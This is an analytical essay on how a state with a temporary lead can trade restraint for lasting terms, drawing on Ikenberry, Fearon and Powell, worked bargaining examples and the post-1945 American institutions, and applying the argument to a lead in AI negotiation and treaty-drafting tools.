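# Strategic restraint by a temporary leader, from the post-1945 order and the Baruch Plan to a lead in AI tools

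## The choice facing a leader whose advantage will not last

In 1945 the United States held the world's only atomic bombs and had its largest economy. American gross national product grew from $88.6 billion in 1940 to $198.7 billion in 1944, according to *American Heritage* magazine, while the war destroyed the economies of Germany and Japan. Macmillan's *Real Gross Domestic Product of the Great Powers, 1938–1945* charts the economic historian Mark Harrison's data on real output, which also show the American economy growing fast while most other warring economies stagnated or were damaged.

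American officials did not expect the atomic monopoly to last. On 11 September 1945 Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, wrote of a "momentary superiority" in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, and guessed that the Soviet Union would learn to make the bomb in four to twenty years. Robert Patterson, who was about to succeed him, wrote in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* (1945) that the scientists, industrialists and officers closest to the work had no doubt that the Soviet Union could do it unaided in the same period. He wrote that this "should serve as the guide to our international policy", though he expected the United States to keep a head start for a while after the monopoly ended.

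The economic lead shrank more slowly, and partly by American design. The Marshall Plan provided American aid to restore western Europe's economies, and their recovery was bound to increase Europe's share of world output. By 1980 the American share had fallen to 26 percent, and the Dupuy Institute's *U.S. versus The World (GDP)* (2018) attributes much of the fall since 1960 to growth in western Europe and Japan.

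A temporary lead is an advantage that its holder or its rivals expect to shrink or end. The holder can try to prolong it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, leaned toward this option before the first bomb had gone off. He wrote in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that if the United States "continues to lead" in atomic weapons, its future "will be much safer". The holder can instead give up part of the advantage, while it still has something to give, in exchange for rules that will still suit it once others have caught up. The United States tried versions of this exchange twice in the years after 1945, with its allies through new institutions and with the Soviet Union through an offer to place atomic energy under international control. A state that leads in certain kinds of AI may soon have a similar exchange to offer.

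### Dominate, abandon or institutionalise

The standard account of this choice comes from *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000), a study of the settlements that followed the great wars, in 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945. *After Victory* argues that a state that wins such a war gains a "windfall" of power and can do three things with it. It can dominate, using its strength to win each dispute over who gets what. It can abandon the other states, withdrawing and leaving them to their own disputes. Or it can institutionalise its position by building an order that weaker states accept and that outlasts the windfall.

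Only an order of this last kind needs the consent of the weaker states, and they have two reasons to withhold it. They fear domination, because the leader may use the new arrangements as another means of getting its way. They also fear abandonment, because the leader may lose interest and leave them exposed after they have come to rely on it. Easing one fear worsens the other. If the leader brings its troops home, domination looks less likely but abandonment looks more likely, and if it keeps a large force in place to prove its loyalty, the fear of domination grows.

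Ikenberry's answer is strategic restraint, in which a strong state deliberately limits its use of power to win the lasting consent of others. It does this through binding institutions, which are organisations or treaties that make it harder for any member, including the strongest, to act alone or leave. Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the founding of several organisations and alliances that Ikenberry interprets this way, including the Bretton Woods institutions for money and lending, the United Nations, NATO and a security treaty with Japan. Such institutions can ease both fears because they make it harder for the leader to leave and limit what it may do while it stays.

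In return for its restraint, the leader locks in terms that will survive a later change in relative power. Ikenberry acknowledges that the United States tried to lock other states in while leaving itself as free as possible. It is therefore puzzling that weaker states would consent, because if they expect the leader's power to decline, they could wait a few years and bargain from a better position.

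Ikenberry thinks a large gap in power helps the leader reach an agreement, because it has more to offer and weaker states have more to fear from having no agreement at all. He also thinks democracies bind themselves more credibly than other states. Realist scholars doubt that institutions bind states this much. Ikenberry describes Robert Gilpin's version of this view in order to dispute it. In that version, an international order reflects the distribution of power, and once that distribution has shifted far enough, conflict breaks up the order and the newly powerful states create another. If Gilpin is right, lock-in is largely an illusion, and a leader that makes real concessions to secure it gets too little in return.

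### Why a bargain that suits both sides can still fail

*Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023), a set of course notes from Pomona College, retells the philosopher David Hume's example of two farmers. One has crops to harvest today and the other tomorrow, and each harvest takes two people. Both would gain by helping each other. But the first farmer will no longer need his neighbour tomorrow, and the neighbour, foreseeing this, may decide not to help today. The problem would not arise if the two jobs happened at the same time, as when two people row a boat.

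This is a commitment problem. A bargain that both sides would prefer fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot credibly promise now that it won't. Neighbours, courts and reputations help farmers keep their agreements, but states have no authority above them to enforce a deal. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses this to explain why governments that fully understand each other may still fight.

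Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, reduced several versions of the argument to one mechanism. Two parties divide a stream of benefits over time, and neither can bind itself to a future division. Each can use force to secure a share, but doing so destroys some of the benefits, and the share each could secure changes as power shifts. The party that is weak for now has to offer the strong party enough to keep it from using force. It can offer all of today's benefits. In later periods it will be stronger and will settle for no less than it could then secure by force, so it can credibly promise only the remainder. If the total offer is less than the strong party could seize today, the strong party uses force.

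Suppose, for illustration, that a war would destroy a fifth of everything in dispute. The leader would win a war today with a probability of 70 percent, so fighting now is worth 0.7 × 0.8, or 56 percent of the original value. The follower's chance today is 30 percent, so fighting is worth 24 percent to it. Both sides therefore prefer any peaceful split that gives the leader between 56 and 76 percent, such as 65 to 35. Now suppose the follower's chance of winning will rise to 60 percent next year. It could then get 48 percent by fighting, so it would reject 35 percent. The leader can foresee that it will then keep at most 52 percent, which is less than the 56 percent it can expect from fighting today. In Powell's notation, with d for the fraction that war destroys and Δ for the rise in the follower's chance of winning, patient states fight when Δ(1 − d) > d. With d at one fifth, a shift of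 more than 25 percentage points is enough.

This problem can arise even when neither side is malicious or misinformed. Fearon stresses that a declining state may fight because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not fear an attack. His historical case is Russia before 1914, whose growing army alarmed Germany and Austria. Russian leaders might have wanted to promise moderation in the Balkans, but the promise would have had little value because Austria would have had to give way once Russia was stronger. Fearon claims only that this logic made Germany more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself. Powell finds the same mechanism outside war, in studies of coups and of parties that build a clumsy agency so that their successors cannot easily undo a policy.

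A temporary leader faces a problem with two sides. One, described by the models, is that the follower may catch up and then break terms it accepted when it was weak. Stimson recognized this risk when he told Truman that an early approach to the Soviet Union meant "gambling on their good faith" and might bring Soviet bombs a little sooner.

The follower cannot safely rely on the leader's promise either. Until the follower has caught up, little stops the leader from exploiting its advantage, whatever it has signed. Fearon compares certain rivals to two gunslingers who would each prefer peace to a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. People keep many bargains because they expect to deal with each other again, but that gives no protection here, because the victim of a single betrayal may not survive to retaliate. A follower that halts its weapons programme because it trusts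 the leader's promise takes a similar risk.

Each side's doubt increases the other's. A leader that expects its terms to be broken later has a reason to take what it can now, and a follower that expects this has a reason to hurry. Stimson warned of such a "secret armament race" if the United States went on negotiating with the bomb "rather ostentatiously on our hip". He proposed offering to stop making bombs and to impound the existing ones, provided that Britain and the Soviet Union made matching commitments. Fearon's theory allows for such a step. He notes that a state whose growing strength frightens others may benefit from limiting the sources of that strength or transferring them away, as European powers sometimes did when they let their rivals make compensating gains. A particular limit may still be too small to be credible.

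### A lead in tools for making agreements

Some AI tools could affect bargaining itself. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes several. In automated negotiation, each party briefs a program to act for it, and the programs negotiate through a neutral mediator, which takes confidential positions from all sides and searches for terms that everyone would accept. Drafting tools analyse the text of a treaty or charter, predict how members will behave under it, look for loopholes and propose safer wording. To check compliance, an AI auditor examines a party's confidential records and reports only whether that party has kept to the deal. 80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* adds forecasting systems, which predict events and estimate the effects of policies.

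An AI-tool lead means having better AI than others for negotiating, forecasting, drafting agreements and checking compliance. Much of this is still prospective. Forethought judges that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation does not yet exist, and it expects diplomats to take up such tools more slowly than businesses. But it also expects that some actors may get the tools earlier, or get better ones. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) makes the broader point that unequal access to capable AI agents could widen differences in power or, under the right conditions, narrow them.

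Suppose two governments are drafting a trade treaty. One has software that can work through how each clause would operate over the next ten years, in thousands of hypothetical disputes. The other has able lawyers but little time. The government with the software could dominate by proposing a clause that looks balanced but favours it in cases that only it has foreseen. Forethought acknowledges this danger in its own proposal, noting that people can exploit the weak points a drafting tool finds as well as repair them. The government could also abandon, by keeping its tools to itself or withdrawing a monitoring service that others have come to rely on. Or it could institutionalise its lead by sharing its analysis of the draft with the other side and putting the tools under common rules that it would have a large say in writing.

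The weaker government also faces a familiar choice between signing a text that its counterpart understands better and waiting until its own tools improve. Either choice gives the leader a selfish reason for restraint. A government that signs may later use better software to analyse the treaty, discover what it gave away and look for a way out. A wary government might refuse to sign anything complicated, and the leader would then gain very little from its superior drafting.

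In Powell's terms, a weapon changes what a state can secure if talks fail, whereas a negotiating tool mostly changes what it can secure within them. A lead in AI tools should therefore frighten rivals less than a lead in weapons, since a government that distrusts the tool can walk away and lose a deal rather than risk losing a war. The AI lead is also much harder to see, because inspectors can count impounded bombs but nobody can easily measure how much further ahead the other delegation is looking.

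An advantage in knowledge is hard to share even when the side that has it wants to. Fearon recounts that before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, Japan had far better intelligence about Russian forces in the region than Russia had about Japan's. If the Russians had known how good Japan's chances were, they might have compromised. But they had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and Japan would have ruined its war plan by explaining it. AI mediators do not remove this difficulty altogether, since Forethought concedes that a party will sometimes still do best by misleading the mediator.

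Better treaty software does not by itself pose a threat on the scale of a lead in AI generally. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure rivals if it alone had systems that outperform people at most or all cognitive tasks. They address the fear that such a country could threaten another state's survival, and that the other state might attack first to prevent it. The online essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to the AI race and finds the commitment problem the more dangerous of Fearon's two causes of war.

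But rivals may not distinguish between the two. A country with the best negotiating tools will probably also have strong AI in other fields, and outsiders tend to infer one from the other. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military analysts treated AlphaGo, a private company's program for playing the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

### What the evidence has to settle

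Both American cases raise two questions. The first is whether institutions restrain a strong state or whether it keeps the rules only while they suit it. The second is whether rivals believe in the restraint when they have to decide. Rivals may doubt a leader that has bound itself thoroughly, or trust one that has done little to earn it.

Evidence that rules restrained a leader has to come from occasions when the leader wanted to act and the rules stopped it or made acting harder. It is more difficult to establish whether other states believed the leader's commitments. The allies who joined the American institutions also faced a Soviet threat, and Ikenberry admits that the Cold War makes the separate effect of the institutions difficult to judge. The Soviet Union might have rejected the Baruch Plan even if it believed the American offer, simply because it preferred to have its own bomb.

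## Trading short-term gains for lasting terms

A leader that practices strategic restraint takes less than it could while it is strong, expecting to keep more than it otherwise would once others have caught up. Whether either side should accept this trade depends heavily on how long the lead would last without it, and on what will hold the other side to the terms afterwards.

### What each side gives and gets

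A state that comes out of a war far stronger than the rest can win most of its disputes with them, but it has to win them one at a time, with threats or payments, and each victory gives the losers another reason to resist when they can. In Ikenberry's bargain, the leader instead agrees to settle certain matters through common rules and accepts that it will sometimes not get its way. *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* (Ikenberry, 2001) describes what the leader gives up as "policy autonomy and discretion". In return, the leader gets cooperation that it does not have to compel. Other states have less reason to combine against it, and they accept rules that suit it and that stay in force after it weakens.

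The weaker states give up some freedom to act independently and the chance to hold out for better terms later. In return, they get a limit on what the leader can do to them and some assurance that the limit will last.

The trade negotiations after the Second World War show the kind of exchange Ikenberry has in mind. The State Department wanted a system of free trade. Britain and the continental governments feared a depression and wanted more protection for their fragile economies. According to Ikenberry, the United States used its money to press them toward its own view, but it preferred agreement to deadlock and ended up far from its first proposals.

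Free traders, supporters of the United Nations and military strategists each built a piece of the order, and he does not claim that anyone planned the whole exchange. The bargain was "largely implicit", which makes his account harder to test, because there is no contract to consult and the governments involved may not have thought they were making this trade.

The bargain works by lowering what Ikenberry calls the "returns to power", or how much a state can gain from being stronger at a given moment. He takes the idea from domestic constitutions. A party that wins an election gets to govern, but it cannot abolish the opposition or cancel the next election, so the losers can safely accept defeat. Among states, the returns to power have usually been high. A strong state could take much of what it wanted and use it to become stronger.

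Lower returns to power make a lead less valuable, but they also make losing it less harmful. A leader that expects to decline may therefore want lower returns for selfish reasons. Ikenberry treats a fully constitutional order among states as an ideal that no postwar settlement has reached, though some have come closer than others.

He also uses the idea to explain why the Soviet Union gave way so easily at the end of the Cold War and accepted a united Germany inside NATO. In his view, Soviet leaders saw that Western institutions made Western states less likely to exploit Soviet weakness. If he is right, the restraint was credible to a rival as well as to allies. But the Soviet Union was in serious trouble by then and may have had few better options.

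### Why weaker states might not wait

According to Ikenberry, one reason weaker states do not wait for the leader to decline is that they would have no protection against domination or abandonment in the meantime.

For western Europe after 1945, abandonment was often the greater fear, because the United States was an ocean away and had withdrawn from Europe after the previous war. Ikenberry quotes Sir Oliver Franks's recollection of how Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, reacted to George Marshall's June 1947 speech offering American aid. Bevin saw the economic benefit, but his first thought was that the Americans were not going to leave again. A government that fears abandonment has little interest in delaying an agreement for ten years to get better terms.

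A less flattering explanation is that weaker states join because the leader has taken away the option they liked best. If the leader will go ahead with whoever is willing, a state that stays out may end up worse off than it was before anyone proposed the institution. Gruber (2009), in *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations*, offers a "power-politics" theory of how states design institutions, and he too accepts that some institutions help to sustain cooperation over the long term. An institution's survival therefore does not show that its weaker members got a good deal.

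Ikenberry's two conditions for the bargain are a large gap in power and democratic members. He argues that democracy helps partly because the separation of powers makes it harder for one leader to change course abruptly. A free press and competing parties help foreign governments judge what the United States intends and how serious it is. Foreign governments can also lobby in Washington, where many people take part in decisions.

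The first condition, a very large lead, is not enough without the second, democracy. Such a lead helps the leader win consent, but it also makes others wonder why such a strong state would keep its word. Democracy can ease that doubt if it makes the leader's conduct easier to predict and influence.

Ikenberry tests the conditions on three settlements. In 1815 Britain led, but most of the other powers were not democracies and could not bind themselves, so a proposed general guarantee of security failed. The clearest sign of this inability was the personal and eccentric foreign policy of Tsar Alexander of Russia. In 1919 most of the Western powers were democracies, and European leaders wanted an American commitment to their security. A deal was within reach, and Ikenberry blames its failure mainly on President Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness and poor use of American power. In 1945 the United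 States had a larger lead than in 1919, its main partners were democracies, and the bargain succeeded.

This pattern fits Ikenberry's argument, but three cases cannot show how much each condition mattered, because both were strongest in 1945. *Pushing Restraint*, a review in The National Interest, also challenges his explanation of 1919, objecting that American military power dissolved almost overnight as the army demobilised, when discussion of the peace treaties had hardly begun. If so, Wilson may have had less to trade than Ikenberry assumes.

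Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises *After Victory* as a "hugely successful first step" but is sceptical of its central idea, binding institutions. In *Reflections on After victory*, Ikenberry (2019) revisits the book's argument about democracy in light of the Iraq War and what he calls the Trump administration's "radical assault" on the post-1945 order. An elected president can evidently turn against the terms his predecessors locked in, even if the separation of powers slows him down.

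### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates what the two sides are trading.

Suppose two states divide something worth 1 in every period. Without an agreement, the leader takes a share h = 0.8 for the next T periods, while its lead lasts, and l = 0.5 in every period after that. Each side also loses c = 0.05 a period to the threats, sanctions and defences that conflict involves. Both sides value a benefit in the next period at δ = 0.9 times the same benefit now, where δ is the discount factor.

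An agreement would end the conflict costs and give the leader the same share in every period, permanently. The lowest share it should accept is

(1 − δ^T)(h − c) + δ^T(l − c).

The leader's minimum is a weighted average of what it would keep without an agreement, which is 0.75 a period during its lead and 0.45 a period afterwards. If the lead will last five periods, the time after it has a weight of 0.9^5, or about 0.59, and the lead itself has the remaining 0.41, so the minimum is 0.573.

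The follower can do the same calculation. Without an agreement it would keep 0.15 a period during the lead and 0.45 afterwards, which averages 0.327. It should therefore concede at most 0.673 to the leader. Any permanent share between 0.573 and 0.673 leaves both sides better off than no agreement. If both expect a shorter or longer lead, the range moves:

| Length of lead that both sides expect | Least the leader accepts | Most the follower concedes |
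|---|---|---|
| 2 periods | 0.507 | 0.607 |
| 5 periods | 0.573 | 0.673 |
| 10 periods | 0.645 | 0.745 |
| 20 periods | 0.714 | 0.814 |

The range is always 0.1 wide, equal to what the two sides together save by avoiding conflict. Trading across time only moves benefits from one period to another, and the follower loses whatever the leader gains from it, so it does not create any room for agreement.

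Powell reaches the same result for a single dispute between two states. A state that concedes just enough to prevent a fight does better than it would by fighting, by exactly the amount the fight would have destroyed. He compares this to a contract dispute, in which both parties prefer binding arbitration to a lawsuit if their chances of winning are about the same either way, because arbitration is cheaper.

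An agreement is therefore worth less if it is expensive to maintain. Powell notes that a state may prefer to fight if deterring an attack year after year would cost more than trying to remove the threat. In the example, if each side still had to spend 0.05 a period on defences in case the other cheated, they would save nothing, and no deal could leave both better off.

### When the two sides expect different things

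Now suppose that the leader expects its lead to last 20 periods while the follower expects to catch up in five. The leader demands at least 0.714 and the follower will concede no more than 0.673, so they cannot agree, even though both would save by ending the conflict and neither intends to cheat. Each expects to do better without a deal than the other thinks it would.

Smaller disagreements don't prevent a deal. If the follower expects to catch up in five periods, the two sides can still agree on a share when the leader expects its lead to last 12 periods, but not when it expects 13. In general, no agreement is possible when h − l, multiplied by the difference between the weights the two sides give to the time after the lead, is greater than 2c. With these numbers, if each period were a year, two governments at opposite ends of Stimson's guess of four to twenty years for the Soviet bomb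 could not have reached a deal.

A deal is easier when the follower expects the lead to last longer than the leader does. If the leader expects five periods and the follower expects 20, both sides would accept any share from 0.573 to 0.814. A leader that privately doubts its lead will last therefore has a reason to make its offer early, before its rivals share those doubts.

The two sides could compare forecasts, but each has a reason to mislead the other. The leader can demand more if it convinces the follower that its lead will last, and the follower can concede less if it convinces the leader that it has nearly caught up. The best evidence for either claim might be details of secret research, which neither side wants to reveal.

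Experience may not correct an overconfident leader in time either. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's capabilities and resolve quite well. But a forecast of how long a lead will last is harder to check than an opponent's current strength. The leader gets conclusive evidence that it was overconfident only when its rivals catch up, and by then it has much less to offer.

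### When the follower catches up

Suppose both sides expect the lead to last five periods and settle on a permanent share of 0.62 for the leader, which leaves the follower 0.38 a period. Once the follower has caught up, it could get 0.45 a period by leaving, even after subtracting its losses from conflict. It will therefore leave unless it would also lose at least 0.07 a period by leaving or breaking the agreement, perhaps through the loss of a market or of military protection.

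Choosing a different share cannot solve this problem. If the leader accepted its minimum of 0.573, the follower would receive 0.427 and would still do better by leaving. If the leader took the largest share in the range, exit costs would have to exceed 0.12 a period to keep the follower from leaving. The better the terms the leader locks in, the more it needs something to hold the follower to them.

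A leader that expects the follower to leave has little reason to sign. It would get 0.62 for five periods and 0.45 after that, an average of 0.52, which is below its minimum of 0.573. It does better by refusing the deal and taking 0.75 now.

A follower that waits averages 0.327, while one that joins and stays gets 0.38. But a follower that joins now and leaves once it has caught up averages 0.42, which is better than either. These payoffs explain why a weaker state would join, but it is harder to see why the leader would offer such terms unless it had good reason to think the others would stay.

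During its lead, the leader could break the agreement and take 0.75 a period instead of 0.62, but it would then lose its favourable share later. If a breach ends the agreement for good, the leader would average only 0.573 from then on, so it does better by keeping its word. This holds only while it expects the follower to stay. Exit costs that will bind the follower in the future therefore also make the leader's restraint more believable today.

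This reasoning assumes that the agreement ends if the leader breaks it. If the leader can ignore a rule while everyone else continues to obey, fear of losing its later share will not restrain it. This is why it matters that the United States tried to keep as much freedom for itself as it could. Followers have less reason to believe the leader's promise if they cannot realistically retaliate or leave.

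The two sides could also agree to avoid conflict without setting permanent terms, with the leader taking 0.8 during its lead and 0.5 afterwards. They would save as much as they would under permanent terms, and neither would ever gain by leaving. On these assumptions, lock-in has no advantage over an agreement that follows the balance of power, so a case for lock-in has to rest on something the example omits.

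### What the example leaves out

The largest omission is that cooperation can make the total grow. If an agreement raised the value to divide from 1 to 1.2 a period, as a more open economy might, the room for agreement would triple, from 0.1 to 0.3. The leader that expected its lead to last 20 periods and the follower that expected it to last five could now agree. The leader could take 0.72 and the follower 0.48, which is more than the follower could get by leaving the agreement, even after it had caught up. A growing economic order can therefore give its members a reason to stay without any further penalty. An arms agreement whose main benefit is to avoid a danger is closer to the original example.

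The two sides may also differ in patience. A leader with a discount factor of 0.7, perhaps because its government thinks mainly about the next election, would demand 0.70 for giving up a five-period lead. The follower, whose discount factor is still 0.9, would refuse. A more patient leader, with a discount factor of 0.95, would accept 0.518. The trade therefore suits a government that cares about what happens after it leaves office. Democratic governments may find it hard to look that far ahead, even if Ikenberry is right that they are better at binding themselves.

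Finally, the example assumes that both sides know when the lead will end and care only about their average outcome. In practice neither knows when it will end, or whether the leader will then fall behind. A cautious leader might accept less than its expected average to protect itself against a steep decline, and a cautious follower might accept less to avoid the worst years of domination. Permanent terms give both sides this protection, which an arrangement that follows the balance of power does not provide. This is probably the best reason to prefer lock-in when cooperation does not produce large gains.

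### If force could settle the matter

In the worked example, conflict never produces a lasting settlement. The leader has to fight for its 0.8 in every period and still loses its advantage when the follower catches up. In Powell's model, force can secure a lasting share, so a declining leader has a much stronger reason to use it before its advantage disappears.

His general condition compares two quantities. One is the increase, from one period to the next, in what the rising side could secure by force. The other is the surplus, which is the amount by which the total value exceeds what the two sides could secure by force between them. Bargaining fails when the first is larger. Let B be the total present value of all the periods, and let F and L be what the follower and the leader could secure by force. With an asterisk for the follower's value in the next period, the condition is

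δF* − F > B − (F + L).

Powell (2004), in *The Inefficient Use of Power*, found the same mechanism at work in Fearon's account of prolonged civil wars.

Suppose the leader is in the last period of its lead and has an 80 percent chance of winning a decisive war that would destroy a tenth of the total value, the same as the combined conflict costs in the first example. Fighting is then worth 0.72 a period to the leader. If it holds back, the follower can credibly offer at most everything in the current period and 0.55 a period from then on, because the follower could by then secure 0.45 by force. That offer averages 0.595 a period, which is less than 0.72, so the leader fights. In terms of the condition, the total value is 10, and the shift of 2.25 exceeds the surplus of 1.

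A binding institution could in principle prevent this war by making the follower's promises more believable. But it would have to hold the follower to 0.31 a period when the follower could secure 0.45 by force. That requires exit costs of about 0.14 a period, twice as high as in the first example.

How often a leader faces this problem depends on how suddenly its advantage can disappear. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, describe large and rapid economic shifts as exceedingly rare. A leader whose rivals are slowly catching up in wealth therefore has more time to arrange the kind of bargain Ikenberry describes than a leader with a weapons monopoly, which can end with a rival's first successful test.

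## How the post-1945 institutions limited American power

The United States made its offer to its allies in parts: a monetary fund and a bank in 1944, a loan to Britain in 1945, aid for western Europe from 1948 and a military alliance in 1949. Each limited American freedom in a different way, and each time American negotiators held something back.

### Votes at the IMF and the World Bank

Delegates from 44 countries met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, in July 1944 and agreed to create the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries that run short of foreign currency, and the World Bank, which lends for reconstruction and development. The Soviet Union sent delegates but never joined either institution. The United States promised foreign governments that it would exchange their dollars for gold at $35 an ounce, and the other members promised to hold their currencies at fixed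 rates. If the United States issued too many dollars, those governments could exchange them and drain its gold reserves.

The United States also capped its potential losses. Each IMF member contributes a set amount, called a quota. The first quotas totaled $8.8 billion, including $2.75 billion from the United States. John Maynard Keynes, the British economist and negotiator, had proposed a system with about $26 billion of credit. The United States, as the main creditor, would have had to supply much of it, and American officials refused a commitment of that size.

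A member's quota in the International Monetary Fund determines most of its votes. The United States began with about a third of the votes, far more than any other country. That was too few to approve a loan alone but enough to block a change in the quotas, which required four-fifths of the votes. As other countries joined and grew, the American share fell, and the members raised the threshold for the most important decisions to 85 percent. *Survival of the International Monetary Fund and Global Economic Cooperation* (2019) puts the American share at 16.52 percent, so the other members cannot reach 85 percent even if they all agree.

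The World Bank has a similar rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Bank*, amending the articles of the bank's main lending arm takes 85 percent of the votes, but approving a project takes only 50 percent. The World Bank's *United States* puts the American share of the votes in that arm at 16.05 percent on 1 April 2026. The United States can therefore block amendments on its own, but the other members can outvote it on individual projects.

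The American veto at the IMF is the most literal case of lock-in. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to give more weight to fast-growing economies such as Brazil and China. The Congressional Research Service told Congress in *IMF Reforms* that the American share would fall slightly and the veto would remain. Congress still took five years to approve the package. By January 2016, according to the IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017), 149 members with 94.04 percent of the votes had accepted the change in the Fund's board that the new quotas depended on.

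The next reform has followed the same course. The IMF (2023) announced that its governors had approved a 50 percent increase in quotas, to a total of about $960 billion. The increase left each member's share unchanged, so it gave no more weight to countries whose economies had outgrown their votes. Lawder and Shalal of Reuters reported in April 2026 that Congress had not approved even this, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and his predecessor, Janet Yellen, both supported it. The IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas* (2026) records that its board extended the deadline for consent again in May, to 15 November 2026.

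Ikenberry argues that the American separation of powers makes the country's promises hard to reverse. The same separation has also made it difficult for the United States to keep its promises at the IMF, where other members can reach an agreement with the Treasury and then wait years for Congress to approve it. The IMF's voting rules limit what the United States can impose in ordinary lending, but they have done more to protect its position from countries that are catching up.

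### The British loan and the Marshall Plan

Britain ended the war short of dollars. In August 1945, soon after Japan's surrender, President Harry Truman stopped lend-lease, the programme that had supplied Britain during the fighting. Keynes went to Washington hoping for about $5 billion, preferably as a gift. In December he accepted a loan of $3.75 billion at 2 percent interest, repayable in fifty annual instalments from 1951. Britain also had to ratify the Bretton Woods agreements, and within a year of the loan taking effect it had to let foreigners who earned pounds in trade exchange them for dollars.

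The United States gave up some interest by charging only 2 percent when it could have charged more. In return it brought Britain, the centre of a large currency bloc, into its monetary system and obtained a promise that would open that bloc to American exporters. Many British politicians resented paying interest to an ally that had entered the war two years after Britain, and Conservative leaders abstained in the House of Commons vote on the terms. Congress approved the loan in July 1946. Britain made the pound convertible on 15 July 1947, but holders of pounds rushed to buy dollars, and the government suspended convertibility on 20 August.

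The loan comes closest of all the American offers to what Ikenberry calls domination. The United States used Britain's weakness to obtain a rule, which lasted five weeks because Britain was too weak to keep it. Britain did repay the money, finishing in December 2006.

The Marshall Plan was more generous. In a speech in June 1947, Marshall asked European governments to draft a joint programme themselves, and sixteen of them met in Paris that summer after the Soviet Union had refused to take part. They first estimated that they needed close to $29 billion, then reduced this to about $22 billion after American officials told them it was too much. Truman asked Congress for $17 billion, and Congress provided about $13 billion over roughly four years from April 1948, mostly as grants.

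Ikenberry calls this kind of exchange a "voice opportunity", a chance for allies to argue their case inside an open American political system. The Europeans wrote the first draft and could see who in Washington opposed it and why. But this gave them less power than a vote would have. Congress approved the money a year at a time, so it could have stopped paying. European governments also had to set aside their own currency to match the grants, and American officials had a say in how they spent it.

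The United States made its larger concession over trade. It had used its loan to Britain to try to force open the sterling bloc within a year. Under the Marshall Plan, however, it let European governments discriminate against American goods while their economies recovered. In 1950 it also put $350 million into a payments union that made trade among European countries easier. The United States gained future customers, more stable partners, and a German recovery that France would tolerate.

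### Troops and consultation in NATO

Twelve governments signed the North Atlantic Treaty on 4 April 1949. Each agreed to treat an armed attack on one member in Europe or North America as an attack on all. European negotiators wanted this to commit the United States to fight, but the Senate wanted to keep that decision in American hands, and the treaty obliges each member only to take "such action as it deems necessary". Any member may leave on a year's notice once the treaty has been in force for twenty years.

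The presence of American soldiers made the promise more believable. After the Korean War began in 1950, the allies set up an integrated command under an American general, Dwight Eisenhower, and in 1951 the United States sent four more divisions to Europe. For much of the Cold War it kept around 300,000 troops there. A Soviet attack on West Germany would have killed many of them in the first days, and no president could easily have stayed out of the war after that. This is a form of tying hands, which means making a promise believable by ensuring that breaking it would hurt whoever made it.

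Integration did less to limit what the United States could do to its allies. An American officer has always held the supreme command, and the president kept control of American nuclear weapons. NATO's council works by consensus, so the United States cannot make the alliance act against a member's wishes, but no ally can stop the United States from acting outside the alliance.

One episode in the 1960s does count as evidence of restraint. In 1966 President Charles de Gaulle took France out of NATO's integrated command and told the Americans to remove their forces. They left within about a year, and NATO moved its headquarters to Belgium. When Hungary announced in 1956 that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, the Soviet army crushed its government within days. The United States had less at stake in France than the Soviet Union had in Hungary, since France remained a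 party to the North Atlantic Treaty and lay behind West German territory, but it still complied with a weaker ally's demand to leave.

### Commitments that grow costlier to leave

Ikenberry thinks institutions become harder to abandon over time because companies, ministries and armies organise themselves around them. An exporter that builds a factory to serve an open market lobbies to keep that market open. An army that left an alliance after forty years of joint planning would have to replace procedures, equipment and supply lines.

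Glaser (2019), in *A Flawed Framework*, sharply criticises this approach but accepts part of the argument. He agrees that alliances and trade organisations are hard to create and therefore hard to re-create. In the short term, even a powerful member can usually only obey the rules or break them, but he argues that a sufficiently powerful state may be able to revise the order to suit itself in the longer term.

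Over time, leaving the institutions also becomes much harder for the allies than for the United States. An ally that relies on American protection may not build certain forces of its own. Glaser cites West Germany and Japan, which went without nuclear weapons. Such an ally would be badly exposed if either it or the United States left. The United States would lose bases, markets and influence, which is serious but not a threat to its survival.

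The process can also reverse. Open trade creates opponents as well as supporters, and if enough voters think they have lost by it, a candidate can win by promising to leave the institutions. Congress evidently saw this risk for NATO, and in December 2023 it passed a law that forbids a president to withdraw from the treaty without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. The law makes formal withdrawal harder, but it cannot make a president send troops to defend an ally.

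### What the allies wanted from the United States

Much of the time, the allies asked the United States to do more rather than using these institutions to protect themselves from it. Ernest Bevin pressed Washington for a military commitment in early 1948, and European governments later asked for more troops and an American commander. The Norwegian historian Geir Lundestad gave this pattern its usual name in a 1986 article, *Empire by Invitation?*. He argued that western European governments sought American economic, political and military involvement and helped determine how far it went.

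Not everyone approved when governments invited American involvement, as the debate over the British loan shows. But governments that mainly feared domination would have resisted American bases and an American supreme commander. An institution that keeps a strong state from leaving can be useful to allies who worry more about abandonment, even if it doesn't stop that state from pressuring them.

Glaser argues that the allies were relatively calm because they trusted what they already knew about American intentions, an explanation that does not depend on binding institutions. Stationing American troops in western Europe made them more vulnerable to the United States, but they did not think it wanted to exploit them, because it was a democracy and had long been reluctant to involve itself in European security. If Glaser is right, a leader without such a reputation could copy the institutions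 exactly and still fail to reassure others.

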